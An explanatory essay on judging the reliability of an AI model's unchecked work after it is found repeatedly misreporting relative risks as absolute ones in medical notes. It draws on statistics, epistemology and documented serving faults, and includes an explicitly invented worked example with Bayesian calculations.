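# How far to trust an AI model's other work after it has failed on one topic

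## The problem and the terms needed to discuss it

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write about almost any subject, and people use them for far more work than anyone has time to check. Sooner or later, a user finds that a model repeatedly makes the same mistake on one topic. The user then has to decide what to do with the model's other work, including what is already on file, what covers other subjects, and what it has yet to produce. That decision depends partly on statistics and partly on how developers build and run the model, because faults can arise at several stages and some affect more of the model's work than others.

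In an invented case, a team has a model write short research notes on medicine, economics, engineering and other topics its clients ask about. A reviewer checks ten of the medical notes against the underlying trials and finds that three report a relative risk reduction as an absolute one. In one of those trials, relapses fell from 40 in 100 patients to 30 in 100. The relative reduction is 25%, because 10 is a quarter of 40, and the absolute reduction is 10 percentage points. The note reports 25 fewer relapses per 100 patients, when the trial found 10 fewer.

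People make this mistake too. In *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks*, Farmer, Freeman and colleagues (2026) mention an advertisement that promised a drug would cut heart-attack deaths by 42%, while the small print showed a fall from 8.5% to 5%, or 3.5 percentage points. They also note that a reader can take a 50% increase on a 10% risk to mean 60%, when it means 15%. In their experiment, which used a BBC news story about mushrooms and mild cognitive impairment, readers who saw only "50%" had to guess the higher of the two underlying risks, which was 19 in 100. Their median error was 11 in 100. Readers who had seen the absolute figures only had to recall them, and their median error was zero. So a client who receives one of the three bad notes would have trouble correcting it. In the diagnostic study *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*,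 real models interpreted words for medical risk inconsistently and, when they gave a number at all, came closer to the lay sense of the words than to clinical guidelines.

The team now has to decide whether the medical notes that nobody has opened are suspect, and whether the economics notes are too, even though nobody has complained about them. It also has to decide whether to treat everything the model has written as unchecked, including notes that clients have already used.

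Most people would judge a model's other work from their experience with colleagues, which may mislead them. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, observe that human errors cluster by topic, so someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong, and will often admit to not knowing calculus. They claim that model errors do not cluster this way. Their essay gives no measurements to support this claim, and it was published in January 2025, several generations of models ago. But if they are right, three bad medical notes from a model would be as much a reason to worry about its work on economics as its work on medicine.

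### Systematic failure

A systematic failure is an error that recurs under stated conditions. For example, the note might get the absolute figure wrong whenever a trial reports its result as a ratio. An error that appears in one run and disappears in the next, given the same request, is not systematic. The distinction comes from the science of measurement, whose vocabulary is maintained by an international committee, the JCGM. The JCGM calls an error systematic if over repeated measurements it "remains constant or varies in a predictable manner", and allows that its cause may be unknown. The team can therefore establish that its model keeps making the error before anyone learns why.

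Writers on language software put more weight on the cause of an error. *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (2026) defines systematic errors as those that share a single cause, such as a term missing from a dictionary, so that one repair fixes them all. Random errors, such as those triggered by novel misspellings, have no common cause. The paper's third class is hallucinations, which a model generates independently of its source text. The slip in the medical notes is probably not a hallucination, since the 25% does follow from the trial's figures and only its meaning has changed. A systematic error can also coexist with a good overall score. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists the consistent misclassification of certain topics as an example, and cautions that annotation errors can distort later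 conclusions even where accuracy is high.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, put a number on the difference. They gave a model the same question at least 30 times, with fresh randomness each time, and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same from run to run, and variance is the part that changes. Error-incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance. It is 0 when the model goes wrong in the same way every time and 1 when its errors have no consistency.

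Suppose the team has its model write each of the ten medical notes thirty times, and scores a note 1 if it contains the slip and 0 if it does not. For a note that goes wrong in a share *e* of its runs, bias² is *e*² and variance is *e*(1 − *e*), which add up to *e*. If the same three notes go wrong on every run and the other seven never do, all the error is bias and the error-incoherence is 0. Something in those three trials then sets off the slip. If instead all ten notes go wrong in about 30% of their runs, bias² is 0.09, variance is 0.21, and the error-incoherence is 0.7. The seven notes the reviewer found clean were then clean by chance. Either pattern could have given the reviewer three bad notes out of ten.

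Even a slip that appears in only some runs can follow a pattern. If it appears in 30% of runs that involve a risk ratio and almost never in others, the pattern is the higher rate in the risk-ratio runs. Such mixtures of systematic error and random variance seem to be common. Hägele and colleagues found both in the models they tested, all since superseded, and the share of error due to variance grew as the models reasoned for longer.

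### Reach, and three senses of "adjacent"

The error rate, *p*, is the share of a given kind of output that contains a given kind of error. The reach of a failure is the set of other outputs for which the same cause raises the error rate. The reach may extend across topics, tasks, sessions or versions of the model, and nobody can determine it from the failed outputs alone.

People usually ask about adjacent work, meaning outputs near the failed one. "Adjacent" covers three kinds of nearness, and an output can be near the failed one in one sense but not in another.

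Work may be adjacent in subject to the work that failed. A note on the history of vaccination campaigns is about medicine, as the faulty notes are, although it may contain no risk figures.

A task may be adjacent to the failed one because it requires the same operation. For example, an economics note reporting that unemployment rose from 4% to 5% isn't about medicine, but to write it the model has to distinguish a rise of one percentage point from a rise of 25%. The model got that same distinction wrong in the medical notes.

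The other work may also be adjacent in origin, because the same session or model version produced it. A note on bridge inspection written in the same conversation as one of the faulty notes shares that note's instructions, history and possibly server.

Which note is most doubtful depends on why the model failed. The main concern is the vaccination note if the model knows too little medicine, or the unemployment note if it confuses ratios with differences. If a bad instruction got into one conversation, the bridge note may be less reliable than either.

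### How an output comes about

Developers collect and clean text, then train a network on it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the network processes billions or trillions of examples, and a learning algorithm adjusts the strengths of its internal connections, called weights, when the network makes mistakes. Gaps and bad habits in the text can carry over into the weights. Farmer and colleagues note that the writers of press releases and headlines often prefer relative risks, and a model trained on a lot of health journalism might have picked up its confusion there.

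The next stage is fine-tuning, in which developers train the model further on a smaller set of examples or rewards. When they use rewards, they reinforce outputs that human raters prefer or that pass an automatic test. This can introduce a fault if the reward favours the wrong thing. For example, if raters preferred striking numbers to modest ones, the model would learn to supply striking numbers. Whatever fine-tuning or earlier training puts into the weights is present in every later conversation, though it may show only on certain requests.

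The remaining steps happen each time someone uses the model. Software splits the request into tokens, short strings that may be whole words or fragments of words and numbers, and the network receives a code for each token instead of its letters. A decimal number may be split into several tokens. Problems at this step depend on how the text is written rather than its subject, so the same string can cause them in a medical note or an economics note.

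The network also receives the operator's standing instructions, called the system prompt, and the conversation so far. The team's own template may be at fault here, because a request in it for "the headline risk reduction in percentage points" could lead a model with no defect to produce all three bad notes. Many models can also use tools such as a search engine or a database, and if a search returns the press release instead of the trial, the model may copy a misleading figure from it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* therefore distinguishes the model from the system around it: GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines models with a chat interface, web access and other software.

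Finally, the network assigns a probability to each possible next token, serving software picks one, and the cycle repeats until the text is complete. The serving software can fail without any change in the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how the company's software sent some requests to servers meant for very long inputs. The fault affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at the start and 16% in the worst hour. Routing was "sticky", meaning that follow-ups to a misrouted request tended to go to the same wrong server. Two notes from one conversation could therefore share a fault that was absent from a third note written by the same model on the same subject that afternoon. Another bug in the same period could exclude the most probable token, so a prompt that worked on one request might fail on the next. This complicates the division between systematic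 and random errors, because a single cause was producing errors that looked random.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a run of complaints in the spring of 2026 to three changes in products built on its models, including the programming assistant Claude Code. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning. A bug discarded the model's earlier reasoning at every turn once a session had been idle for over an hour. A new line in the system prompt limited the length of replies, which lowered the score on one evaluation by 3%. The changes did not affect customers who used the same models through Anthropic's programming interface. Because each change affected different users on different dates, the combined effect looked like a broad and inconsistent decline, but a user who blamed the model would have been mistaken.

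People often call the cause of a model's failure topic-specific or architectural. A topic-specific cause affects only one subject, as missing training data might. An architectural cause, strictly speaking, lies in the design of the network or in the way software encodes its input. Many people use "architectural" loosely for anything built into the whole model, which would include a badly chosen reward.

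### Unverified and unreliable

The team's third question, whether to count all the notes as unchecked, mixes up how reliable the notes are with how well the reviewer has checked them. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework from the US standards institute, uses an international standard's definition of reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. Calling the economics notes unreliable therefore means claiming that they fail too often under some stated conditions, which requires evidence. An output is unverified if nobody has yet checked it by a method that would probably have caught an error, regardless of how likely it is to contain one.

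A check's value depends on its detection rate, *d*, the share of existing errors that it catches. An editor who reads the notes for style will catch almost none of these slips, because "25 fewer relapses per 100 patients" reads as smoothly as "10 fewer". The reviewer who opened the trials has verified the risk figures in the other seven medical notes, but not the dosages or side effects unless she checked those too. Her discovery may change the team's estimate of how many unchecked notes contain errors, but those notes were already unverified before she began.

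### Two opposed answers

People who have had to rule on such cases disagree about what one proven failure means. The blog post *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026) explicitly raises the question of what a single invented reference implies about the rest of a paper. According to 404 Media, Thomas Dietterich of the preprint server arXiv said that clear evidence of unchecked model text means "we can't trust anything in the paper". ACL, a scholarly association for computational linguistics, likewise treats a fabricated citation as damage to the whole document. But the board of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, told Fortune (2026) that wrong references do not necessarily invalidate a paper's content.

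The case for discrediting all of the work starts with how it was produced. Dietterich argues that a telltale error proves the authors did not check what the model wrote, including the parts that look fine. The team could reason the same way, since whatever was supposed to catch a misstated risk missed three. A reader also cannot tell good notes from bad by their tone because, as Schneier and Sanders point out, a model sounds equally confident when it is wrong. In medicine, the harm from one more bad figure may well outweigh the effort of checking a hundred good ones.

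Those who would judge each output on its own reply that whether a statement is true doesn't depend on the model's other statements. An author may have used a model only to format a citation, in which case a botched entry doesn't make the experiment less sound. They can also point out that current systems are uneven, or "jagged", as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls them. The same system does well on difficult benchmarks and fails at some basic tasks, so a failure on one task is weaker evidence about its other work than it would be for a person. And a rule that rejected all of a model's work after one proven error would rule out every current model, since they all sometimes produce false statements.

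Anyone who distrusts the economics notes has to explain how a fault in the medical notes would also affect them. Anyone who trusts them as much as before has to explain why evidence about their source should count for nothing, since nobody would reason that way about a thermometer that had just read two degrees too high. The main practical difference is that people who hold the first view would set the notes aside until someone had checked them, while people who hold the second would keep using them until someone found a fault.

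## How one failure should change the estimate for other work

The two sides disagree about how much a fault in the medical notes reveals about notes on economics or engineering. The team can quantify this with Bayes' rule, which revises probabilities in light of new evidence. The team lists the possible explanations and gives each a starting probability, called a prior. It then multiplies each prior by the probability of the reviewer's findings if that explanation were true, and rescales the results to add up to 100%.

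Suppose the team considered three hypotheses about the model before the review (all figures here are invented). It gave a 90% probability to the model being sound, with errors in 2% of notes on every topic. It gave 8% to a local hypothesis, under which 30% of medical notes and 2% of all others contain an error, and 2% to a general hypothesis, under which 30% of notes on every topic contain one. The expected error rate outside medicine was then 0.98 × 2% + 0.02 × 30%, or about 2.6%.

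The reviewer then found three bad notes in ten. That result has a chance of about 27% if the error rate is 30% and about 0.08% if it is 2%, so it is some 320 times as probable if the medical notes have a fault as if the model is sound. The probability that the model is sound falls from 90% to under 3%, which is low enough for the team to drop that hypothesis. The local and general hypotheses both put the medical error rate at 30%, so the result does not change their relative probability. The local hypothesis is still four times as probable as the general one, which puts them at 80% and 20% once the team has dropped the hypothesis that the model is sound.

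expected error rate outside medicine = 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 2% = 7.6%

One failure has therefore roughly tripled the estimate for notes that nobody has opened, though the estimate is still far below 30%. Further medical checks would not change it, however many errors turned up. Someone has to open notes outside medicine to learn about the economics notes.

### Ten checks outside medicine

Suppose the reviewer picks ten non-medical notes at random and finds no errors. The chance of that is 0.7¹⁰, or 0.028, under the general hypothesis and 0.98¹⁰, or 0.817, under the local one.

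probability of the general hypothesis = (0.2 × 0.028) / (0.2 × 0.028 + 0.8 × 0.817) ≈ 0.9%

The expected error rate outside medicine drops to 0.009 × 30% + 0.991 × 2%, or about 2.2%. If one of the ten is wrong, the chance of that result is 10 × 0.3 × 0.7⁹ = 0.121 at a 30% error rate and 10 × 0.02 × 0.98⁹ = 0.167 at a 2% error rate. The same formula then gives a probability of about 15% for the general hypothesis.

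| Errors in ten random non-medical notes | Probability of the general hypothesis | Expected error rate outside medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet checked | 20% | 7.6% |
| 0 | 0.9% | 2.2% |
| 1 | 15% | 6.3% |
| 2 | 79% | 24% |

It takes about eight clean notes to offset one error here. Each error multiplies the odds of the general hypothesis by 0.3/0.02, or 15, while each clean note multiplies them by 0.7/0.98, or about 0.71.

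The 20% prior is a judgement, and people will differ over it. A colleague who shared Dietterich's suspicion might start at 50%, which would make the expected rate outside medicine 16%. After the same ten clean notes she would be at about 3%, close to the rest of the team. A colleague who started at zero would stay there whatever the reviewer found, because zero multiplied by anything is zero. Statisticians call the advice against such priors Cromwell's rule.

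These estimates assume that the reviewer catches every error in the notes she opens. If she catches only half, the probability of the general hypothesis after ten apparently clean notes is about 5% instead of 0.9%. If she catches none, it stays at 20%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008, revised 2021) describes an extreme case that philosophers call bootstrapping. A driver named Roxanne reads her fuel gauge, believes it, and notes that the gauge was right this time. After many such readings she concludes that the gauge is reliable, though nothing she did could have exposed a faulty one. A reviewer would be doing much the same if she compared each note's risk figures only with the model's own summary of the trial.

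### What the two hypotheses hide

The team's estimate depends mostly on its assumption that the error rate outside medicine was either 2% or 30%. If the true rate were 10%, ten random notes would all contain no errors about 35% of the time, and the calculation would still have led the team to expect an error rate of 2.2%.

Without the two hypotheses, the team can ask which error rates the ten clean notes make implausible. If the error rate is *p*, the chance that *n* random notes are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For ten notes, that chance is 5% when *p* is about 26%. At any higher rate, ten clean notes would occur less than one time in twenty, and in that sense the team has 95% confidence that the rate is below 26%. To bring the bound down to 1%, the reviewer would need 299 clean notes, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05.

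The rule of three is a shortcut for this calculation. When *p* is small, (1 − *p*)ⁿ is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ, which equals 5% when *np* is about 3, so the upper bound is roughly 3/*n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), for *n* above 30, as a caution for anyone who has not yet had a disaster with a procedure. For ten notes it gives 30%, slightly above the exact 26%, but for 300 it gives 1%.

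Doctors need the rule of three because a run without trouble is easily mistaken for safety. *Estimating risk when zero events have been observed* describes a hypothetical hospital that moves low-risk heart patients to ordinary beds without monitors and, after six months and 100 patients, has had no cardiac arrests. By the rule of three, the risk could still be as high as 3%. Treating a risk as zero because no events have been seen can also make later calculations badly wrong. Smith, Winkler and Fryback (2000), in *The First Positive*, consider a test for a condition that affects one person in 250,000. The test has given no false positives in 13,000 people. If the true false-positive rate is 1 in 13,000, only 4.9% of positive results are correct, whereas a rate of zero would imply that all of them are.

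The team would also be wrong to treat the 26% upper bound as its estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that people who use upper bounds to be conservative can get worse answers when they use those bounds in later decisions. If the team put the error rate at 26% for the economics notes and 30% for the medical notes, it would divide its checking time almost equally between them, even though it has found three errors in the medical notes and none in the economics notes.

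There is also no neutral prior to fall back on. Laplace's rule of succession, which treats every error rate as equally likely at the start, estimates the rate after ten clean notes at 1/12, or 8.3%. The Jeffreys prior, another standard "noninformative" prior, gives 0.5/11, or 4.5%. Winkler and colleagues therefore recommend building a prior from everything the analyst knows and carrying the full range of resulting uncertainty into the decision. The team tried to do this with its two hypotheses, but they were too narrow because they excluded every rate between 2% and 30%.

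### Errors found by looking for them

The calculations also depend on how the reviewer chose her notes. Suppose a colleague, alarmed by the medical notes, searches all 400 economics notes for a muddled percentage and finds one. Under the local hypothesis, those 400 notes contain about eight errors, and the chance that they contain none is about 1 in 3,000. Under the general hypothesis, they contain about 120. A determined search would find at least one error in either case, so finding one leaves the probability of the general hypothesis at 20%. If the same error had appeared in a single note drawn at random, that probability would have risen from 20% to 79%.

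The colleague should report both how many errors she found and how many notes she read. Nine errors in 400 notes would fit the local hypothesis, and 115 would fit the general one. If she had read all 400 carefully and found none, the team would have to doubt both hypotheses. Client complaints usually provide only the number of errors, and a lack of complaints is only weak evidence that the notes are correct, because many readers cannot spot a misstated risk.

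Selection may have distorted the medical figure as well. If the reviewer opened those ten notes because a client had complained about some of them, 30% is probably too high for medical notes in general. The high error count might also be due to chance. If the team had checked ten notes on each of twenty topics, and the true error rate was 5% on every one, there would still be about a one in five chance that at least one topic had three or more bad notes. If that topic was medicine, the team would call it a medical failure and look for a medical cause, even though the extra errors had arisen by chance.

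### Giving each topic its own rate

A hierarchical model deals with both the narrow choice of rates and the danger of picking out the worst topic. It gives each topic its own error rate and treats those rates as draws from one shared distribution. This is usually a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The average rate across topics is α/(α + β), and the larger α + β is, the closer together the topics' rates are. The number of errors in a sample from one topic follows a binomial distribution, as in repeated tosses of a biased coin, so statisticians call the model beta-binomial.

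If the reviewer finds *x* errors in *n* notes on a topic, the estimate for that topic is

(α + *x*) / (α + β + *n*)

The parameters therefore act like notes that the reviewer has already seen, α of them bad and β good. Suppose the average error rate is 5%. With α = 1 and β = 19, topics are fairly alike. Three errors in ten medicine notes then give an estimated error rate of 4/30, or 13%, for medicine, while ten economics notes without errors give 1/30, or 3%, for economics. With α = 0.1 and β = 1.9, the average is still 5% but topics differ widely, and the estimates are 26% for medicine and 0.8% for economics. The more alike the team believes its topics to be, the closer the estimate for a topic with extreme results will be to the average.

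In both versions, the estimate for an unchecked topic stays at 5% whatever happened in medicine, because α and β are fixed. If the team is unsure of α and β and has to learn them from the notes, errors in one topic change the estimate for others. Suppose the team gives an 80% chance to an average error rate of 5% and a 20% chance to an average of 20%, so its estimate for an unchecked topic starts at 8%. If topics are fairly alike (α + β = 20), three errors in ten medical notes have a probability of 2.4% under the lower average and 17% under the higher one, and the estimate for an unchecked topic rises to about 15%. If topics differ widely (α + β = 2), the probabilities are 2.4% and 7.8%, and the estimate rises to about 12%.

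How much to distrust a model's other work depends on how much its error rates vary between topics, which people have measured. One topic gives almost no information about that variation, so the team needs error counts from several, including topics where it expects to find no errors.

The statistical model also treats all topics as interchangeable, so a bad result in medicine raises the estimated error rate for economics and for bridge inspection by the same amount. If the AI's trouble is with percentages, economics deserves more suspicion than bridge inspection, but the team would have to group its notes by operation to find that pattern.

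### Which process produced the failure?

Choosing how to group cases is an old problem in probability theory, called the reference class problem. A statistician estimates the chance that something is true of one case by counting how often it is true of similar cases, but every case resembles others in many ways. An unchecked note on unemployment might be both an economics note and a note that compares two percentages. Perhaps 2% of the economics notes are wrong, and perhaps 30% of the notes that compare two percentages are. Both figures could be accurate, but they imply very different chances that this note contains an error.

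In 2007 the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that a version of the reference class problem arises on every serious interpretation of probability, so we can't avoid it by treating the probability as a degree of belief about this one note instead of a frequency in a group. Devanesan (2023) makes a similar point about medicine in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, arguing that a doctor who states a personal degree of belief about a patient still has to decide which objective facts should determine it.

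Epistemologists face a closely related problem. Reliabilism is the theory that a belief is justified if and only if a reliable process produced it. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, object that nobody has explained how to identify the process. In their example, Smith looks out of her window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple and forms the belief that a maple is nearby. That sequence of events happened once, and only a kind of process, which can recur, has a success rate. Smith's process belongs to several kinds. Forming a belief by sight is fairly reliable, recognising a maple by its leaves is more reliable, and classifying a tree through a solid obstruction, in this case a window, is generally unreliable.

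When the model wrote a bad medical note, it was writing about medicine, converting a ratio into a difference, and following the team's template. All three descriptions are correct, and each gives a reason to doubt a different set of other notes.

Conee and Feldman insist that the choice of description follow from a principle. Otherwise, they say, it is like claiming that the "suitable type" of horse wins races and then using the results to decide which type is suitable. A team could easily do this by calling the fault medical while the economics notes look fine, then calling it numerical as soon as one of those notes looks wrong. The team would never be wrong, and it would never learn anything.

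One family of replies relies on how ordinary people describe processes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an experiment by Martin Jönsson in which people watched clips of characters reaching conclusions and largely agreed on verbs for how they had reached them. This agreement could give philosophers a standard description. It helps the team less, because most people would probably say that the model "got the medicine wrong", and their agreement wouldn't make medicine the cause. Conee and Feldman describe an onlooker who dismisses Smith's identification of a bird because she only glimpsed it in bad light. He has a specific process in mind, identification by sight, but she actually recognised the bird's song.

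Other philosophers look to science to identify the process that forms a belief. William Alston proposed that only one description of that process is psychologically real. Conee and Feldman object that a pot of water boiling at sea level fits three descriptions that are all physically real: water boiling at that pressure, water boiling, and a liquid boiling. Jack Lyons later proposed describing the process by its full algorithm and every condition that affects it in a lawlike way, such as the lighting. This rules out many irrelevant descriptions, but the ones it leaves are very narrow.

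A group can also be too narrow. If the team counts only notes produced in exactly the same way as the faulty one, it may be left with that single note and an error rate of 100%. To avoid this, James Beebe proposes using the broadest group that cannot be divided further in a way that changes the success rate. Julien Dutant and Erik Olsson replied that his method either fails to pick out a single group or divides cases so finely that each group contains only successes or only failures. In practice, a team would run out of data before it met either problem. If it finds no errors in a group of two notes, the 95% upper bound on that group's error rate is still 78%.

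The philosopher Michael Bishop offers a further reply, arguing that every plausible theory of justification faces some version of the generality problem, so it cannot count against reliabilism in particular. Conee, in *The specificity of the generality problem*, denies that Bishop's examples trouble every theory. Juan Comesaña argued that any theory must explain what it is for a belief to be based on evidence, and that reliabilists could use that explanation to identify the relevant belief-forming process. Matheson (2015), in *Is there a well-founded solution to the generality problem?*, replies that this fails and that theories which tie justification to evidence face no parallel difficulty. According to PhilArchive, an archive of philosophy papers, it is unsettled whether any of the proposed solutions works.

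Alvin Goldman, who founded the theory, argues that if Geraldine sinks more than 80% of her basketball shots, her friend Henry can tell that she is doing something reliable without being able to describe it. This seems right, and it helps people who have to act before philosophers agree. But Henry has watched Geraldine shoot from particular spots in a particular gym. The team needs to predict how the model will do on notes unlike those the reviewer has opened, so it has to know which differences between notes affect the model's performance.

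Unlike Smith's critics, the team has hundreds of notes to work with instead of one belief. When two groupings predict different error rates for the same notes, the team can check those notes. For example, grouping by subject predicts that economics notes that compare percentages will be wrong about 2% of the time, while grouping by operation predicts about 30%. Checking ten such notes would usually show which prediction is closer. A factorial test extends this approach by varying subject and operation separately. These checks don't identify the one true description of the process, but the team doesn't need it as long as its grouping predicts where the errors are.

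### What a clean sample covers

A low error rate across a mix of work is compatible with a much higher rate for one kind of work in it. Suppose the reviewer opens 299 random non-medical notes and finds no errors, which puts the overall error rate for such notes below 1% with 95% confidence. If one note in twenty compares two percentages, her sample includes about 15 of them, which is only enough to put their error rate below 18% with the same confidence. An 18% error rate in a twentieth of the notes would add just 0.9 percentage points to the overall rate, so both bounds can hold. If a client then orders a series of notes comparing unemployment and interest rates over time, the relevant bound is 18%, although neither the model nor the evidence has changed.

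Alston's definition of reliability, which Conee and Feldman adopt, has the same restriction. It counts how often a process yields truths in the situations people typically encounter, and those situations change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds a difficulty that Matthew Frise raised in 2018: a process can be more reliable at one time than at another, as weather forecasting is better now than it was twenty years ago. A model can change overnight, when its developer replaces the version or edits the system prompt. The 299 clean notes would then still be good evidence about the old version on the old mix of requests. The team could apply them to next month's notes only by assuming that nothing relevant had changed, and would otherwise have to draw a new sample.

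## How the cause of a failure sets its reach

A team that knows why its model fails can better guess where it will fail next and check that work first. Most causes leave a sign that a user can look for without seeing inside the model.

### Input encoding

Because a model receives a code for each token, the word "strawberry" may reach it as two or three numbers, with no letters to count. In 2024 many chatbots said the word has two r's instead of three. A model can learn spellings from training text where people spell words out, but it is then recalling the spelling instead of inspecting the word.

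A fault in how a model encodes text can appear in any subject. A model that miscounts the letters in "strawberry" may also make mistakes when spelling a drug name backwards or copying a product code. The fault gives little reason to doubt the same model's summary of a trial, because summarising doesn't depend on individual letters. A user can test for the fault by changing how the text is written without changing what it means. For example, putting hyphens between the letters of "strawberry" usually gives each letter its own token. If the model then counts correctly, the original error probably came from the encoding.

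Models that reason before they answer often do this unprompted, writing out the word's letters and counting them one by one. The leading models of 2026 therefore rarely fail on the best-known examples, although one that answers without reasoning can still get them wrong. Counting whole words is easier, since a common word is often a single token. In *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2026), each of the sixteen models kept for the experiments got more than 93% of single items right on every task, including one that involved counting a given word. Researchers still take precautions against encoding errors. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, built a test of long tasks from short English words and two-digit numbers so that tokenisation would not distort the results.

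### Thin or stale training data

Models learn a fact poorly if their training text rarely mentions it. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2023) found that a model's accuracy on a factual question rose with the number of training documents relevant to that question. Training text also stops at some date, so a model working from memory may describe a guideline that doctors have since replaced.

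When a model fails because it lacks knowledge, the failure does extend across the subject, but that subject is usually narrower than "medicine". A model may be reliable on heart disease and poor on a rare metabolic disorder, or reliable on both but only for information available up to last year.

If a model fails because it lacks a fact, giving it a document containing that fact should help. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) asked ten models questions that require combining several facts, and scored the answers from 0 to 100 by their overlap with the correct ones. On one set of questions, the average score rose from 31 without documents to 68 with a search system. On the hardest set, which required a chain of four facts, it rose only from 11 to 20. Missing knowledge seems to explain much of the shortfall on the first set. On the hardest set, either the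 search failed to find the right passages or the models failed to connect them.

The three bad medical notes don't fit this pattern well, since the model had the trials' figures.

### The training objective

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, which biases it towards the kind of text people usually write and makes it less reliable when the correct answer is unusual. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to decode a simple cipher. It succeeded 51% of the time when the answer was a probable sequence of words and 13% of the time when the answer was improbable, though the decoding procedure was the same.

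In 2024 the same group tested o1, an early OpenAI model trained to reason before answering. It did much better, especially on rare variants of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first. But it was still more accurate, and used fewer reasoning tokens, when the right answer was probable. Newer models have long since replaced GPT-4 and o1, so these results are mainly useful for describing the mechanism. They can't show how strong the effect is in a model released in 2026.

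A model that tends to produce familiar text is most likely to err where the truth looks odd, such as a surprising trial result or a name with a rare spelling. A user who suspects this cause can check whether the wrong answers are consistently more ordinary than the right ones. It could explain the bad medical notes if "25% fewer" is a far more familiar phrase in health writing than "10 fewer per 100". The economics notes would then be at risk wherever one phrasing is similarly more common in economic writing. Later training with rewards can weaken this tendency, but it can also introduce habits that spread to unrelated subjects.

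### Faults in serving the model

Faults in the servers and software that run a model affect some of the requests made during a period of time, and the pattern of affected requests can be very irregular. Anthropic's September 2025 postmortem describes three overlapping faults of this kind. The first began on 5 August and sent some Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. A routine change in how the company distributed traffic made it much worse on 29 August. About 30% of people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The share of misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's platform and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

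If the team had written 400 notes through Anthropic's own service during the worst hour, on 31 August, each in its own conversation, it could have expected about 64 of them (16%) to go to the wrong servers. Not all of those would have contained errors. A team using the same model through Google that day would have had almost no reason to worry.

The second fault, a misconfiguration that began on 25 August, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very rare. An answer in English might contain a Thai or Chinese word, and code might contain an obvious syntax error. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. A team could search its files from those days for foreign characters, although a file without any might still contain a wrong English word.

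The third bug, which could exclude the most probable token, was harder to find. Different parts of the calculation ran at different levels of numerical precision and could identify different tokens as the most probable. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding a second defect, in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. When engineers removed the workaround in late August, the shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results. The bug's behaviour changed with the number of requests the chips were processing together and with whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5. It could not reproduce the bug in Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution.

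A serving fault is a likely explanation if errors cluster by date, or if the same request succeeds a week later on the same version of the model. Providers' incident pages can help with the dates, but they may appear late. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) announced on 12 September that the company had identified the causes and put fixes in place, more than five weeks after the first fault began. Early complaints had looked like the usual variation in feedback, and the company's evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A team therefore can't assume that a period was free of faults because its provider has announced none. To check its notes against a later announcement, the team needs to have recorded the time, model, platform and conversation for each one.

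### The conversation so far

A model's next reply depends on the whole conversation before it, including its own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues studied this with a simple task. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. At each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. All but the two smallest models got the first step right almost every time.

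If a model's accuracy on each step were a constant *p*, the number of steps it could complete with a 50% chance of making no mistake would be

ln 0.5 / ln *p*

which is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy. In fact, the best of the first seven models they tested fell below a 50% success rate within 15 turns when it answered without reasoning. Accuracy on individual steps was falling as the conversation went on.

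Accuracy may have fallen because the conversation was getting longer or because it contained errors. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones and varied the share that were wrong. When every earlier answer was correct, the largest models were still nearly perfect at turn 100. As the share of wrong answers rose, accuracy at turn 100 fell, even in those models. A step counted as correct if the model added the right number to its current total, even if that total was wrong, so the models were making new mistakes as well as carrying old ones forward.

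Mistakes can also carry forward into later steps. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026) examines agents, systems that let a model take a series of actions with tools. As the chain of steps grew longer, a small Llama model's accuracy fell from 70% to 54% when it was given a correct history at every step, and from 70% to 17% when it had to build on its own results. None of the models tested got a step right immediately after getting one wrong. Correcting the first wrong result and rerunning the later steps might repair much of a chain like this.

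Sinha and colleagues found that Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were no less accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong. These models did not refer to the earlier answers in their reasoning. Deleting the history also helped models that did not reason, but asking them to check their own answers only partly fixed the problem.

*Contextual Drag* (2026) is less encouraging. It finds that when the context contains failed attempts at a problem, reasoning models produce new solutions that stay close to the old ones and repeat similar errors, generally even when the prompt labels the attempts as incorrect. The effect is strongest in smaller models with public weights and weaker but still present in frontier models. One small model, GPT-OSS-20B, got worse as it repeatedly revised its own work.

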